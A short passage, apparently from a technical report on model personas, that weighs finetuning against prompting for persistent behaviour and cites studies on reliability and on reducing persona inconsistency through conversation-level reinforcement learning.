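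Finetuning makes sense when these steps don't fix the failure, the behaviour needs to last, and there is enough good data. Ostermann and colleagues rate full finetuning as more reliable than prompting on its target task, but expensive and prone to damaging other abilities. It may work especially well against fading. Leins and colleagues cite a study in which reinforcement learning on whole conversations reduced persona inconsistency by more than 55%. On a closed model without a tuning service, the remaining options are a better prompt, more frequent reminders or a different model.
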